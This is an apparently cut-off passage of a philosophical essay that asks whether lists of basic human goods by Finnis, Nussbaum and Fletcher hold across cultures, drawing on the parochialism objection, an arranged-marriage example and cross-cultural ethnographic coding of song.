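# Do lists of basic human goods hold across cultures?

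## Three lists of basic goods and the complaint against them

According to objective-list theories of well-being, some things benefit people whether or not they want or approve of them. Most versions include several such things, such as friendship and knowledge. Philosophers call these basic goods, meaning that they benefit a person in themselves and not only as a means to something else. Several philosophers have proposed lists of basic goods for human beings in general. Whether any such list holds across cultures is partly a practical question, because a government, an aid agency, or a company whose AI assistant advises people in many countries may want a single standard of what is good for people.

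Well-being here means how well a person's life goes for that person. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) uses wealth as its stock example of something that is not part of well-being, because wealth is valuable only for what it brings. Well-being also differs from moral goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a charitable gift, which may be morally good and good for the people it helps without necessarily being good for the donor.

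Since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), philosophers have usually sorted theories of well-being into three kinds. Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it consists in getting what one wants, and many count only the desires a person would have if fully informed, because uninformed desires can be a poor guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an orphan raised in a monastery who turns down work as a cook or gardener outside because he has no conception of either life. He would quite possibly have been better off leaving. But full information may not solve the problem. John Rawls imagined a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. Some desire theorists accept that this is the best life for her. Objective-list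 theorists can say that she is missing things that would do her good whether or not she wants them.

Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, classifies these theories differently. He separates enumerative theories, which specify what is good for people, from explanatory theories, which give the reason why it is good. The Ten Commandments, for example, list wrong acts, while divine-command theory explains what makes acts wrong. Desire theory is explanatory, since it identifies no particular goods until we know what somebody wants. Fletcher treats hedonism as a list with one item, pleasure. To show this, he describes an ascetic who avoids pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul. If the ascetic feels pleasure anyway, a hedonist must say that it is good for him even though he doesn't want it, and people object to objective lists for the same reason. The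 distinction is not very firm (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same view can often be restated either way), but it is useful here. Suppose people everywhere wanted friends and did better with them. An objective-list theorist would welcome this finding, but a desire theorist could also accept it and add that friends are good for people because people want them. Perfectionists, who think the basic goods are good because they perfect human nature, would explain it differently again. So evidence from many societies bears more directly on what belongs on a list than on why it belongs there.

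### The lists

John Finnis, a legal philosopher and the leading contemporary defender of natural law theory, published a list of seven basic goods in 1980. Life covers health and freedom from the pain of injury and illness. Knowledge means knowing things for their own sake, and gossip or a detective story can satisfy the desire for it as well as mathematics can. Play is any performance that people enjoy for itself. Aesthetic experience is the appreciation of beauty in nature or art. Sociability ranges from minimal peace between people to full friendship, in which one acts for the friend's sake. Practical reasonableness is using one's own intelligence to decide what to do and what sort of character to have. The seventh is religion, which Finnis puts in inverted commas because he means a concern with the origin and order of the universe and one's place in it. An agnostic who thinks seriously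 about those questions shares in it too.

Finnis held that these seven are the only basic goods, and that anything else worth pursuing is an aspect or combination of them. He also thought that none of them outranks the rest. A scholar may reasonably put knowledge first for a whole career, and someone who is drowning will think only of life, but Finnis attributed such differences to the people and their circumstances, not to the worth of the goods.

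He has since changed the list. In 1980 he treated having children as part of the good of life, and raising them as a matter of friendship and knowledge. He later decided this missed something and added marriage, meaning the committed union of a man and a woman, as a separate good. In the same revision he made aesthetic appreciation part of knowledge and widened play to skilful performance in work or play, so the list still has seven goods.

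The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists capabilities. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something, whether or not the person uses it, and the doing or being itself she calls a functioning. Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen, with whom she developed the approach. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving are in the same state as far as nutrition goes, but the one who fasts could eat. The opportunity has to be real in two ways. Someone whose schooling has fitted her to argue about politics lacks the capability if her government silences her, and so does someone who is legally free to criticise the government but never learned to think critically or speak in public. Her ten central capabilities, somewhat shortened, are these:

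1. Life: living to the end of a life of normal length.
2. Bodily health: good health, including reproductive health, with enough food and adequate shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, safety from violence (sexual and domestic violence included), opportunities for sexual satisfaction, and choice about having children.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: using one's mind with the help of an adequate education; making and enjoying works of one's own choice; freedom of expression and of worship; having pleasurable experiences and avoiding useless pain.
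5. Emotions: loving, grieving, and feeling longing, gratitude and justified anger, without fear or anxiety stunting one's development.
6. Practical reason: forming a conception of the good and reflecting critically on the plan of one's life, which requires liberty of conscience.
7. Affiliation: living with others and showing concern for them; having the social bases of self-respect, with protection against discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, sexual orientation, caste or religion.
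8. Other species: living in relation to animals, plants and the natural world.
9. Play: laughing and enjoying recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: taking part in politics, with free speech and association; holding property and seeking work on equal terms with others, freedom from unwarranted searches, and work that involves mutual recognition among workers.

Fletcher's own list is much shorter. It contains achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. He chose goods that all involve some favourable attitude in the person who has them. One cannot have a friend without caring about the friend, or achieve something without having aimed at it. He is answering the philosopher Peter Railton's worry that an account of someone's good is intolerably alienated if that good might fail to engage the person at all. A list containing only such things as filling a certain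 social role or living in a certain kind of community would imply that people with those things were doing well even if they loathed them. Fletcher's list does not imply this, but it answers the worry only in part, because it includes pleasure and would still count the ascetic's unwanted pleasure as a benefit to him.

The table sets related items beside one another. The matching is rough, since the authors cut the territory in different places.

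| Subject | Finnis | Nussbaum | Fletcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and health | Life | Life; bodily health; bodily integrity | No item |
| Knowledge | Knowledge | Part of senses, imagination and thought | No separate item; falls under achievement or virtue |
| Beauty and art | Aesthetic experience (later part of knowledge) | Part of senses, imagination and thought | No item |
| Friendship and attachment | Sociability | Affiliation; emotions | Friendship |
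| Play | Play (later skilful performance) | Play | No item |
| Directing one's own life | Practical reasonableness | Practical reason | No item |
| Religion | Religion | Religious freedom, within other items | No item |
| Marriage | Marriage (later addition) | No item | No item |
| Self-respect | No item | Its social bases, within affiliation | Self-respect |
| Pleasure and happiness | No item | Pleasurable experience, within senses, imagination and thought | Pleasure; happiness |
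| Achievement | Partly, in the later skilful performance | No item | Achievement |
| Virtue | No item; virtues are ways of pursuing the goods | No item | Virtue |
| Nature and other species | No item | Other species | No item |
| Political and material control | No item | Control over one's environment | No item |

Friendship is the only good that all three authors clearly include. Finnis's and Nussbaum's lists overlap much more with each other than with Fletcher's. Both include life, knowledge, play and the direction of one's own life. Only Finnis lists marriage and treats religion as a good in itself. Only Nussbaum includes other species and a share in political power, and only Fletcher lists virtue. Some omissions are deliberate. Finnis leaves out pleasure because he thinks it is an aspect of enjoying the other goods, not a separate good. Fletcher leaves out knowledge because he suspects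 that including it would count the same benefit twice. When knowing something seems to benefit a person, the benefit may come from achieving an intellectual aim or exercising an intellectual virtue. His omission of autonomy, aesthetic appreciation, love and freedom is less significant, because he had not yet tested them.

### What each list is for

Lists with the same headings may still make different claims. Finnis was writing about how people reason towards a choice, and for him a basic good is a reason for acting that needs no further reason behind it. If a woman says she is reading a tedious book to find out whether its argument is right, her behaviour makes sense even to people who would never open the book. It does not follow that she ought to be reading it. To work out what she ought to do, Finnis relies on nine further principles, which Cordeiro Rodrigues (2016) sets out in *Can Natural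 Law Provide an Adequate Account of Normativity?* They include having a coherent plan of life, avoiding arbitrary preferences between persons, and respecting every basic good in every act.

Nussbaum's list concerns what a government owes its citizens. She argues that a decent political order must secure at least a threshold level of all ten capabilities for everyone, and that a surplus of one cannot make up for the lack of another. Adults can then decide what to do with these opportunities. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum (2003) cites the American Amish, who believe it is wrong to take part in political life but still endorse citizens' right to vote. An Amish farmer who never votes is therefore not a counterexample to her list, though he might be one to a theory on which voting makes every life go better. In the same article she recommended the list for comparing the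 quality of life in different places, but by 2011 she was more guarded and wrote that her theory of justice offers no comprehensive assessment of the quality of life, even for comparative purposes.

Fletcher offers only a theory of well-being. He gives no weights to his six goods, and he covers what makes a life go well, leaving what makes it go badly for other work. He also insists that if something would be good for you, it does not follow that other people may foist it on you.

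Because of these differences, one list can fail without the others failing. If an ethnographer described a people who never play and seem no worse off, that would be a problem for Finnis, but Nussbaum could answer that she asks only for the opportunity to play, and Fletcher does not list play. Good evidence that political participation adds nothing to most people's lives would not count against Finnis or Fletcher, and Nussbaum might still defend participation as something that equal citizens are due. Similarly, the success of one list need not support the others. A country could write all ten capabilities into its constitution without showing that achievement is good for anyone. The lists are not wholly independent, however. Evidence that friendship benefits people only in certain societies would count directly against both Finnis and Fletcher, and Nussbaum would have to explain why every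 state must protect affiliation.

### How each author defends the list

Finnis says that the basic goods are self-evident, though he does not claim that everyone accepts them or feels certain of them. People grasp that knowledge is worth having only after asking questions and finding that some of them have answers. Nor does he derive the goods from facts about human beings. Even if everybody wanted knowledge, he argues, it would not follow that knowledge is good. When he surveys what human societies value, he treats the findings as reminders of what might be worth pursuing, not as premises. For knowledge alone, he also argues that a sceptic who seriously asserts that it is not worth having is offering that assertion as something worth knowing.

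Some critics ask why someone who thinks the basic goods are self-evident should need anthropology. Cordeiro Rodrigues replies for Finnis that the findings help to remove doubts, but he concedes that if friendship proved to be unknown in many cultures, its self-evidence would be doubtful. This concession is important because it allows evidence from other societies to count against the list. Another difficulty is that Finnis added marriage to his list late. He can say that people, himself included, may at first formulate a self-evident truth badly, but then the current list could be badly formulated too.

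Nussbaum starts from human dignity and asks what a life worthy of it requires. She does not derive the answer from human nature, because people are born with a capacity for cruelty as well as for thought, and she thinks only some capacities deserve support. She therefore argues for each item on her list. In defending play, for instance, Nussbaum points to women who do a job all day and then all the housework and care at home, which cuts them off from friendship, health and politics, and she adds that play is also part of what makes a life worthwhile. She refuses to choose items by counting supporters, because deprived people may stop wanting what is out of their reach, a pattern she and Sen call adaptive preferences.

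Nussbaum still cares about agreement. Her earlier work began from spheres of experience that all human lives share, and the present list has changed through years of discussion across cultures. She calls it open-ended and hopes that people with very different religions and philosophies can each endorse it for political purposes, which is known as an overlapping consensus. *Public Reason and the Central Human Capabilities* (2025) identifies an ambiguity here between the capabilities as substantive moral principles and the consensus as the method of justifying them. Wide disagreement undermines the list if it needs the consensus, but is only a practical obstacle if the moral argument is enough.

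Fletcher appeals to considered judgements about cases. To test whether an item is missing from his list, he asks us to imagine two people with identical bundles of goods and then give one of them the item. If that person now seems better off, the item may belong on the list. To test whether an item should come off, he asks us to imagine two people who differ only in how much friendship they have, for example, and to judge whether their well-being seems equal. Fletcher grants that the results are open to revision, since we may be responding to what an item leads to and not to the item itself. He denies that this makes his list more arbitrary than its rivals, because a hedonist cannot say much about why pleasure is good for people either, and all explanation stops somewhere. This seems right, but philosophers who use the method do not all arrive at the same list. Rice (2013), in *Defending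 the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, also appeals to considered judgements, and his examples of basic goods include meaningful knowledge and autonomy, neither of which is among Fletcher's six.

The parochialism charge is that a list offered as universal expresses the ideals of a particular culture or class, in these cases that of Western or highly educated authors. On this view, what strikes such an author as self-evident, as required by dignity, or as the better of two imagined lives reflects where the author grew up and studied. In a reply to his critics, Finnis addresses one version of the charge, that we cannot separate our understanding of the basic goods from the local morality we were raised in, or cannot separate it enough to get moral guidance from it.

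## Stating what is supposed to be universal

Whether that charge succeeds depends on what someone means by calling a good universal. A person who says this of friendship could mean any of five things, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Every society has friendship. | A well-described society in which nobody has friends. |
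| People everywhere value friendship for its own sake. | A society whose members want friends only for what friends bring, such as food in a famine. |
| People everywhere rank friendship alike. | Two societies whose members, facing the same choice between friends and wealth, regularly choose differently. |
| Friendship benefits people everywhere. | A society in which people with friends do no better for having them. |
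| Friendship is good for everyone, whether or not they agree. | A person who has real friends, is mistaken about nothing relevant, and is no better off for it; or a sound argument that nothing can benefit people who don't care about it. |

The easiest of these claims to check is that every society has a certain thing, but confirming it shows little about whether the thing is good, since every society also has illness. Finding whole peoples who didn't know of it would be more informative, because an author who listed it would have to explain how those peoples had missed a basic good.

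It is harder to find out whether people value something for its own sake. A herder who visits his friend every week may value the friendship itself, or may only want someone he can count on in a drought. To tell which, we would have to see what he does once he no longer needs the help. The answer can also depend on which people we ask. *Culture and Subjective Well-Being* (Suh and Oishi, 2004) describes a study of several African nations by Kim-Prieto and Eid. About half of the Nigerian participants considered joy, affection, pride and contentment very desirable, while many of the others considered pride undesirable. A general claim that Nigerians do or do not value pride would be a poor summary of that result.

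None of the three lists in the previous section ranks its goods by importance, so none depends on people ranking them alike. Kraut (2013), in *Human Diversity and the Nature of Well-Being*, argues that a theory of well-being can be a list and still allow that many kinds of lives are good. A fisherman with a large family and a solitary scholar may draw on the same goods in very different proportions. But a government that wants to combine the goods into a single score has to weight them, so it must deal with disagreement about their ranking.

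In *On Happiness and Human Potentials*, the psychologists Ryan and Deci (2001) present self-determination theory, according to which people have basic psychological needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness. They claim that thwarting these needs does psychological harm in every culture, but not that all cultures value them equally. Testing this claim requires a measure of well-being that does not already include the needs being tested. Ryan and Deci note that other psychologists, Ryff and Singer, include good relationships in their definition of well-being, whereas in self-determination theory relatedness is a cause of well-being. Under Ryff and Singer's definition, no study could find that good relationships fail to contribute to well-being.

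Only the last claim in the table is distinctive of objective-list theories. It has two parts, "for everyone" and "whether or not they agree", and either can be true without the other. Insulin is good for a diabetic who refuses it, but it would harm most other people. And something could be good for everyone only because everyone happens to want it. In *Rejecting Well-Being Invariabilism* (2009), written before he proposed his own list, Fletcher argues against the assumption that, roughly, whatever adds to well-being in one case must do so in every case. He finds this assumption in hedonism, desire theory and objective-list theories. If he was right, some goods might benefit people regardless of what they want and still not benefit everyone.

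### Agreement as evidence

Almost everyone thinks that bodily pain is bad. *Non-Relative Virtues* (Nussbaum 1987) retells how the Stoics, who denied that pain was bad by nature, explained this belief. When a newborn baby cries, the adults assume that its cold, harsh new surroundings are hurting it, and they hurry to comfort it. After enough repetitions, the baby learns to think of pain as bad, so early that nobody remembers the lesson. Nussbaum finds the story highly implausible, and it is, but it is coherent. If it were true, everyone would be wrong to agree that pain is bad by nature, so agreement cannot prove that something is good for people.

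A good can also be universal without everyone agreeing that it is. An objective-list theorist who says that knowledge is good for everyone includes people who think it a waste of time, so their disagreement alone doesn't refute the theory. Some of them may also have had little chance to find out whether knowledge is good for them, or may have the adaptive preferences that Nussbaum warns of.

Agreement that something is good for people is still evidence that it is, if they would be more likely to agree when it is good than when it is not. The ratio P(agreement | good) / P(agreement | not good) measures the strength of that evidence. If, for illustration, the first probability were 0.9 and the second 0.3, the ratio would be three, and someone who started at even odds should end up at three to one.

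The second probability is often high. Rulers everywhere have reasons to encourage loyalty, so we would expect widespread praise of loyalty even if it didn't benefit loyal people. Agreement is also weaker evidence when the opinions share a source. Ten societies that got an opinion from the same missionaries provide little more evidence than one. Agreement is stronger evidence when the people who agree have lived both with and without the thing.

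If agreement would raise the odds, disagreement must lower them, at least a little. A defender of a list may answer that the dissenters are deprived and have come to expect less, but that claim needs its own evidence, such as people changing their minds once they have more options. Without it, the defender is counting only the responses that favour the list.

Philosophers who defend lists already rely on evidence of this kind. Rice, for example, appeals to people's considered judgements to argue for goods that are meant to be independent of anyone's attitudes. This is consistent, because judgements can be evidence of goods that do not depend on them, just as a thermometer reading can be evidence of a temperature that does not depend on the thermometer. But the judgements in philosophical articles usually come from a small group of similar people, which is one reason to want evidence from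 elsewhere.

### Whether there is one question to answer

Some psychologists have drawn a stronger conclusion from cultural differences, that there is no universal notion of well-being. Tiberius (2004), in *Cultural Differences and Philosophical Accounts of Well-Being*, attributes this conclusion to John Chambers Christopher and to Ryan and Deci, and argues against it. Christopher's position, as Ryan and Deci report it, is that definitions of well-being are inherently rooted in cultures and that nobody can assess well-being in a value-free way, because every understanding of it is a moral vision of what it means to be well. Attributing the conclusion to Ryan and Deci is odd, because although they call Christopher's argument instructive, their own theory holds that thwarting the same three needs does harm everywhere.

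Tiberius replies by separating two philosophical projects. A formal analysis of well-being explains what we are asking when we ask how well someone's life is going for her, while a substantive account explains what makes it go well. Two people who argue over whether a monk or a father of six has the better life disagree about substance, but they can do so only because they are asking the same question. If one meant "holier" and the other meant "richer", they would not be disagreeing. Tiberius concludes that the cultural differences psychologists have found do not undermine the formal project, so there might be a universal notion of well-being. Suh and Oishi, who edited the journal issue containing her article, take her to show that cross-cultural research on well-being must assume a universal definition, at least in the abstract. This seems right, because a psychologist who reports that well-being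 comes from one thing in Japan and another in the United States is using one notion for both countries.

Tiberius allows that cultural differences bear on substantive accounts, though not always as directly as one might assume. For example, Uchida, Norasakkunkit and Kitayama argue in the same issue that people in North America attain happiness mainly through personal achievement and self-esteem, and people in East Asia mainly through supportive relationships. A hedonist could accept this and say that pleasure is the only good in both regions and that people reach it by different routes. An objective-list theorist could say that achievement and friendship are good in both and that each society makes one of them easier to attain. To challenge a list that includes friendship, the researchers would have to show that friendship does North Americans no good.

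None of this is a defence of lists. Christopher could agree that everyone is asking the same question and still maintain that every answer expresses some culture's moral vision. But an answer's roots in one culture don't show that it merely expresses that culture's vision. The germ theory of disease has roots in nineteenth-century European laboratories, and it is also true outside Europe. Tiberius later developed what she calls the value fulfilment theory, which ties people's well-being to their own values. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* discusses this theory. In the abstract of a talk, ANU School of Philosophy's *Happy Immoralists and Satisfied Loners*, Tiberius asks whether someone without friends can achieve well-being. Objectivists answer no and subjectivists yes. She suggests that the two answers reflect different perspectives with different practical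 uses, and argues for a way of recognising both that preserves an important subjective sense of well-being.

Contextualists about well-being deny that any single standard applies in every context. Fletcher has objected that, if they were right, people discussing well-being would constantly talk past one another. Östlund (2024), in *Well-Being Contextualism and Capabilities*, defends contextualism by replying that theorists' shared formal aims give them a common subject, so they need not agree about what well-being consists in. This is close to Tiberius's point, but Östlund uses it to defend the view that there are many standards. His contexts include discussions of young children and of the elderly, so his view would challenge a single list even within one country.

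He also distinguishes between one good realised in different ways and goods that themselves differ from context to context, which is useful for comparing cultures. People can get adequate nutrition, for example, from rice, potatoes or bread. Similarly, friendship is a general good, and formal blood brotherhood is a local form of it practised in some societies. Anyone using the distinction still has to decide whether two unfamiliar practices are forms of one good or two different goods.

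### From shared problems to rival answers

Nussbaum's *Non-Relative Virtues* contains a method for deciding this. She was writing about virtues, against relativists who think that any list of them just reflects the traditions of the society that produced it. They often cite Aristotle's portrait of the "great-souled" man, who sounds like a Greek gentleman. Nussbaum replies that Aristotle did not collect his virtues from local opinion, because many of the traits he describes had no name in Greek and he had to make names up.

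On Nussbaum's reading, Aristotle begins with a sphere of experience, an area of life in which nearly everyone has to make choices. Everybody faces danger and death, has bodily appetites, deals with slights, and takes some attitude to their own worth. He then gives a thin definition of the virtue for that sphere. Courage, for example, is whatever it is to be steadily disposed to act well in the face of danger. This definition fixes what "courage" refers to but leaves open what acting well involves. Competing thick specifications then give different answers to that question. Nussbaum compares the word "thunder". People hear a noise in the clouds and name it, and then one person attributes it to Zeus while another gives a physical explanation, so they have rival theories of the same noise. In the same way, she treats Christian humility and Greek greatness of soul as rival accounts of the proper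 attitude to one's own worth, even though the two names suggest opposite answers.

It follows that no society can lack anything corresponding to a given virtue, because everyone has to choose, well or badly, in the sphere that the virtue covers. This result is weaker than it may appear, since it follows from the definition rather than from evidence about human societies. It also leaves open whether any society has found a good answer.

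To get from virtues to goods, we need the features of human life that make these spheres so widespread. Nussbaum suggests eight:

1. Mortality. Everyone faces death and, after a certain age, knows it.
2. The body. Human bodies have much the same needs and weaknesses everywhere, whatever people make of them.
3. Pleasure and pain. Every culture has a conception of pain, and the conceptions largely overlap.
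4. Cognitive capability. People everywhere reach for understanding.
5. Practical reason. People everywhere take part, or try to take part, in planning and managing their lives.
6. Early infant development. Everyone begins as a hungry and helpless baby who depends on others.
7. Affiliation. People feel some fellowship with other people and need their company.
8. Humour. Every human life seems to need some room for laughter and play.

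She offers these as suggestions and expects others to add or remove items. Her evidence for them varies widely. For the body, she cites the physiology of nutrition, which is the same in all ethnic groups. For infancy, she relies on the psychoanalysts Sigmund Freud and Melanie Klein, and on an anecdote about Klein persuading an anthropologist that a puzzling event expressed mourning. She calls her claim about humour somewhat bold.

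Most items on Nussbaum's later list of capabilities have a counterpart among the eight. The exceptions are living with other species and controlling one's environment, for which she needs another argument.

### Three objections to the method

Nussbaum states three objections to her own proposal. The mildest is that a single debate may have more than one good answer. People who try to explain thunder have all heard the thing they are explaining, but people with different ideas of courage share only a predicament, and there may be several good responses to it. They may not even see themselves as competing with anyone.

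She grants that a single question may not have a single answer, and says she doesn't need one. Debate may rule out some accounts of a virtue and still leave a few. A general account may also have many local versions. One general account of friendship, taken from Aristotle, is that friends do each other good and wish each other well, enjoy each other's company, know that all this is mutual, share a conception of the good, and in some sense live together. English and Athenian friends could both fit this account, though their customs about visiting differed. A decision can depend on local circumstances and still be simply correct, not just correct relative to local opinion, as when a navigator allows for the day's weather. All the general accounts remain open to revision.

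This reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that variety alone rules out objectivity. It does less to show that debate can eliminate the bad answers. One of Nussbaum's examples is a law of the Greek city of Cyme, which convicted a man of homicide if the prosecutor could produce enough of the prosecutor's own relatives as witnesses. Hardly anyone would defend that law. Her other example is basing our view of human worth on original sin, and she says that ruling this out would be an enormous achievement. But very many Christians accept some version of it, and the essay contains no argument that should change their minds. Critics who make the parochialism charge want to know whose judgements the debate should trust, and Nussbaum mostly leaves that question to other papers.

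Her second objector says that there are no shared experiences to start from, because culture shapes the experiences too. The Epicureans thought that people who learn to regard a vegetarian diet as inadequate come to feel an appetite for meat. According to Michel Foucault's history of sexuality, the Greeks treated sexual desire, like hunger and thirst, as something to master, and attached no great moral importance to whether a man's partner was male or female. The objector concludes that a modern argument about homosexuality does not continue a Greek one.

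Nussbaum considers this the really serious threat. She concedes that nobody has access to uninterpreted experience, but denies that this makes all interpretations equally good. She adds that relativists underestimate how much people from different cultures recognise in one another's lives. Modern audiences, for example, care about the characters in Sophocles' *Antigone*. People from different parts of the world can discuss hunger as if they were talking about the same problem. When a traditional society meets a new technology, its members understand it well enough to consider whether it would help them.

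I think this reply is enough for hunger, pain and death. The body limits how differently people can experience starvation, and Nussbaum is right that cultural differences look small beside it. The reply is weaker for sexuality and for one's own worth, where culture may change the question as well as the answer. The evidence from conversation is also rather selective, because people who attend international discussions about the quality of life are not a random sample of their societies. Nussbaum says that when these conversations break down, it is usually because somebody present is committed to relativism as a theory. A critic could say instead that these people are the ones who noticed the misunderstandings.

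The last objection is that we could abolish some of the spheres. Aristotle complained that societies without private property leave no opportunity for generosity. If generosity depends on property, and people could live without property, generosity does not belong on a universal list. Marx went further and expected communism to remove the need even for justice as his contemporaries understood it.

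Nussbaum answers that some circumstances are so central that a being without them would not be leading a human life. She includes mortality, dependence on the world outside us, thought, practical reasoning and sociability. The reply works for these, since nobody is trying to find out what would be good for immortals. In response to Marx, she suggests that new problems may replace the one removed, and says that he never describes communist life in enough detail for us to judge. It is fair to ask for that detail, but its absence does not refute him. She concedes that it is an open question whether the virtues connected with property belong on the list. Her later list of capabilities includes holding property on equal terms with others. She may well have good reasons for that, especially in societies where some people hold property and others cannot, but they will have to be political reasons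 about equality, not the claim that every human life involves property.

### How broad the description should be

A blood brother is a kind of friend, and friendship is a kind of affiliation. Affiliation must therefore be at least as widespread as friendship, and friendship at least as widespread as blood brotherhood, whatever fieldwork finds. An author worried about counterexamples can always make them rarer by describing a good more broadly.

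The same reasoning doesn't work for benefit. Affiliation also includes violent marriages and membership of criminal gangs, so it may well benefit people less reliably than friendship does. A list can exclude the bad cases by adding a standard, as Nussbaum does when she mentions well-wishing and mutual enjoyment. But each addition may also exclude something worth keeping. Requiring friends to share a conception of the good, for example, might exclude a friendship between a devout Hindu and an atheist. Alternatively, a list can define the good as "whatever it is to do well in one's relations with other people". That is good for people everywhere, but only by definition, and it doesn't help anyone work out how to treat a neighbour.

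Friedman (2021), in *Friendship as a Non-Relative Virtue*, applies Nussbaum's method to friendship. She criticises Aristotle's account, compares it with an alternative based on contemporary understandings, and concludes that dialogue across cultures and periods is promising. The two accounts seem to have the same subject. Blood brotherhood would be a harder test, because it may involve duties towards a person one does not especially like.

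One way to check whether a description is too broad is to see whether it favours either of two courses of action that people actually disagree about. If it never does, it may still be true, but nobody can use it as a standard.

### A woman whose parents arrange her marriage

Many lists of basic human goods include something like directing one's own life. Suppose a woman's parents look for a husband for her and introduce her to a man they consider suitable, and she marries him. Does she have this good?

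Nussbaum's list of eight features includes practical reason, which means taking part, or trying to take part, in planning and managing one's life. Nussbaum says that people would hardly acknowledge a being who altogether lacked it as human. Under this broadest description, a woman who is introduced to a possible husband exercises practical reason, since she has surely thought about whom to marry and how to live. But so does a woman whose parents lock her in a room until she consents to marry, because she too is trying to manage her life, though she is failing. Described this broadly, the good is about as universal as anything could be, but the description doesn't distinguish between the two women's situations.

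A narrow description would equate directing one's life with independence, which implies that a woman should find her own husband and decide without relying on her family. This gives very definite guidance, and it counts against the first woman's marriage even if she was delighted with her parents' choice. It is also clearly open to the charge of parochialism, because it mistakes one local form of the good, courtship as many Western people practise it, for the good itself.

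A description in terms of volition, which means endorsing what one does, lies between these. Ryan and Deci use "autonomy" in this sense and complain that other researchers keep confusing it with independence. They cite some evidence that it predicts well-being outside the West too, though the argument here does not depend on that. A woman can rely on her parents and endorse doing so. Finnis's practical reasonableness probably belongs at this level too, since a woman who defers to her parents because she thinks they judge men more shrewdly than she does has used her own intelligence. The locked-up woman has not endorsed anything. So this description rules out locking women up, which some families defend, but allows both arranged marriages and love matches.

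To apply it, we would have to know whether she had a say in which men her parents considered, and what would have happened if she had said no. One woman might embrace the marriage even though her father would have beaten her if she had refused. She has volition but not the capability, since she had no real opportunity to choose otherwise, and we might wonder whether she came to embrace the marriage because there was no alternative. Another woman might be free to refuse but marry without enthusiasm to please her mother. She has the capability but not much volition. Under Nussbaum's list, a government should help the first woman, while Ryan and Deci's theory gives more reason to worry about the second. If an author simply writes "autonomy" on a list, we can't tell which of the two women lacks it.

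Even when a woman is free to refuse, she may lose a lot by refusing. If her parents would be disappointed for a month, few people would say that she had no real choice. If they would never speak to her again, she can direct her own life only by giving up some of her closest relationships, which are also on the lists. Finnis, Nussbaum and Fletcher do not say how to weigh these two goods against each other, and women in different societies may weigh them differently.

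## Checking the list against the ethnographic record

The simplest claim for a list of basic goods is that every society has the things on it. Finnis makes several such claims in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), where his list appears. He writes that all human societies show a concern for life. They accept self-preservation as a proper motive, and none permits killing without some fairly definite justification. They also show a concern for truth by teaching the young about both practical matters, such as avoiding danger, and speculative ones, such as religion. All of them know friendship and value play. All treat their dead with some ritual that differs from how they dispose of rubbish, and all respect certain powers or principles as suprahuman.

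Some of these claims would be hard to refute. People who go to war or carry on a blood feud nearly always have a fairly definite justification, so a very violent society could still satisfy the claim about killing. The claim about friendship would be easier to refute, since an ethnographer might describe a people who have only relatives, allies and enemies.

Finnis relies on surveys of anthropology for evidence, including Edward Westermarck's *Ethical Relativity* (1932), Alexander MacBeath's *Experiments in Living* (1952), Morris Ginsberg's *On the Diversity of Morals* (1956), and May and Abraham Edel's *Anthropology and Ethics* (1959). Westermarck's book is the most persuasive of these because he was arguing for relativism, yet he concluded that the important moral differences between peoples come from differences in factual knowledge, religious belief, reflection and living conditions.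 He made one exception, for disagreement about how wide a range of people we have duties to. But all four books appeared before 1960 and probably drew on many of the same ethnographies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be.

Finnis's survey also doesn't match his list. He finds some notion of property in every society, but he leaves it off the list because he classes it as a means. The list includes aesthetic experience and practical reasonableness, but he makes no claim about either in the survey. He can accept these differences because he doesn't infer the goods from the survey, and he calls any such inference fallacious. For example, someone might argue that knowledge must be valuable because great or mature people have valued it. *Justification in Finnis' Natural Law Theory* (2000) explains his reply that we count those people as great only because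 we already understand that what they do is worthwhile. The argument's premise therefore depends on its conclusion. Still, Cordeiro Rodrigues concedes that the list would be in doubt if many peoples didn't know friendship, so it is worth checking whether they do.

### Coding what ethnographers wrote

Nobody can visit every society, so researchers test claims about all of them by reading what ethnographers have written. An organisation called the Human Relations Area Files keeps a database of ethnographic documents, which covered 315 societies at the time of the largest study below. Its indexers have tagged the paragraphs by topic, using more than 750 headings such as mourning, infant care and warfare. A researcher defines what to look for, chooses a sample of societies, finds the relevant passages, and records whether the thing is present or absent in each society.

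A few regions could easily dominate a sample, so the choice of societies matters. The anthropologist George Murdock sorted the world's cultures into 60 clusters, and the Probability Sample File contains one traditional society from each, with about 45 million words of text in total. Murdock and Douglas White published another widely used sample, the *Standard Cross-Cultural Sample*, in 1969. They named the most dependable authority on each society so that different researchers would code the same descriptions.

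Mehr, Singh and colleagues (2019) applied the method to music in *Universality and diversity in human song*. They searched all 315 societies for paragraphs that indexers had tagged as music or that contained a word such as "singers", and found music in 309. They then checked ethnographies outside the database and found music in the other six societies too (the Turkmen, Dominican, Hazara, Pamir, Tajik and Ghorbat peoples). An ethnographer may leave out singing simply because they were studying something else, such as farming. Anyone who codes a good as absent therefore needs an ethnographer who reports its absence, or at least one who would have mentioned it if it were present.

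They then collected 4,709 descriptions of singing from the 60 societies of the Probability Sample File. All of these societies have songs with words. The occasions for singing vary in how formal, rousing and religious they are, but they vary about six times as much within societies as between them. The Kanuri, for example, sing less formally on average than any other people in the sample, yet a song of average formality would not seem out of place among them. Singing therefore looks like a general good with many forms, though most of these forms are found in nearly every society rather than being local.

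Music is closest to what Finnis calls aesthetic experience, and how far these results support him depends on why people sing. Mehr and colleagues tested 20 hypotheses about what singing is associated with. To account for each ethnographer's special interests, they compared passages about song with random passages from the same documents. They identified topics both by the indexers' tags and by a computer search for related words. Both methods linked song with several activities, including dance, healing, religious activity, mourning and infant care, and both supported 14 of the 20 hypotheses. In many of these settings, people sing for a further purpose. A mother who sings a lullaby wants her baby to sleep. She may also enjoy the tune, but ethnographers seldom record that.

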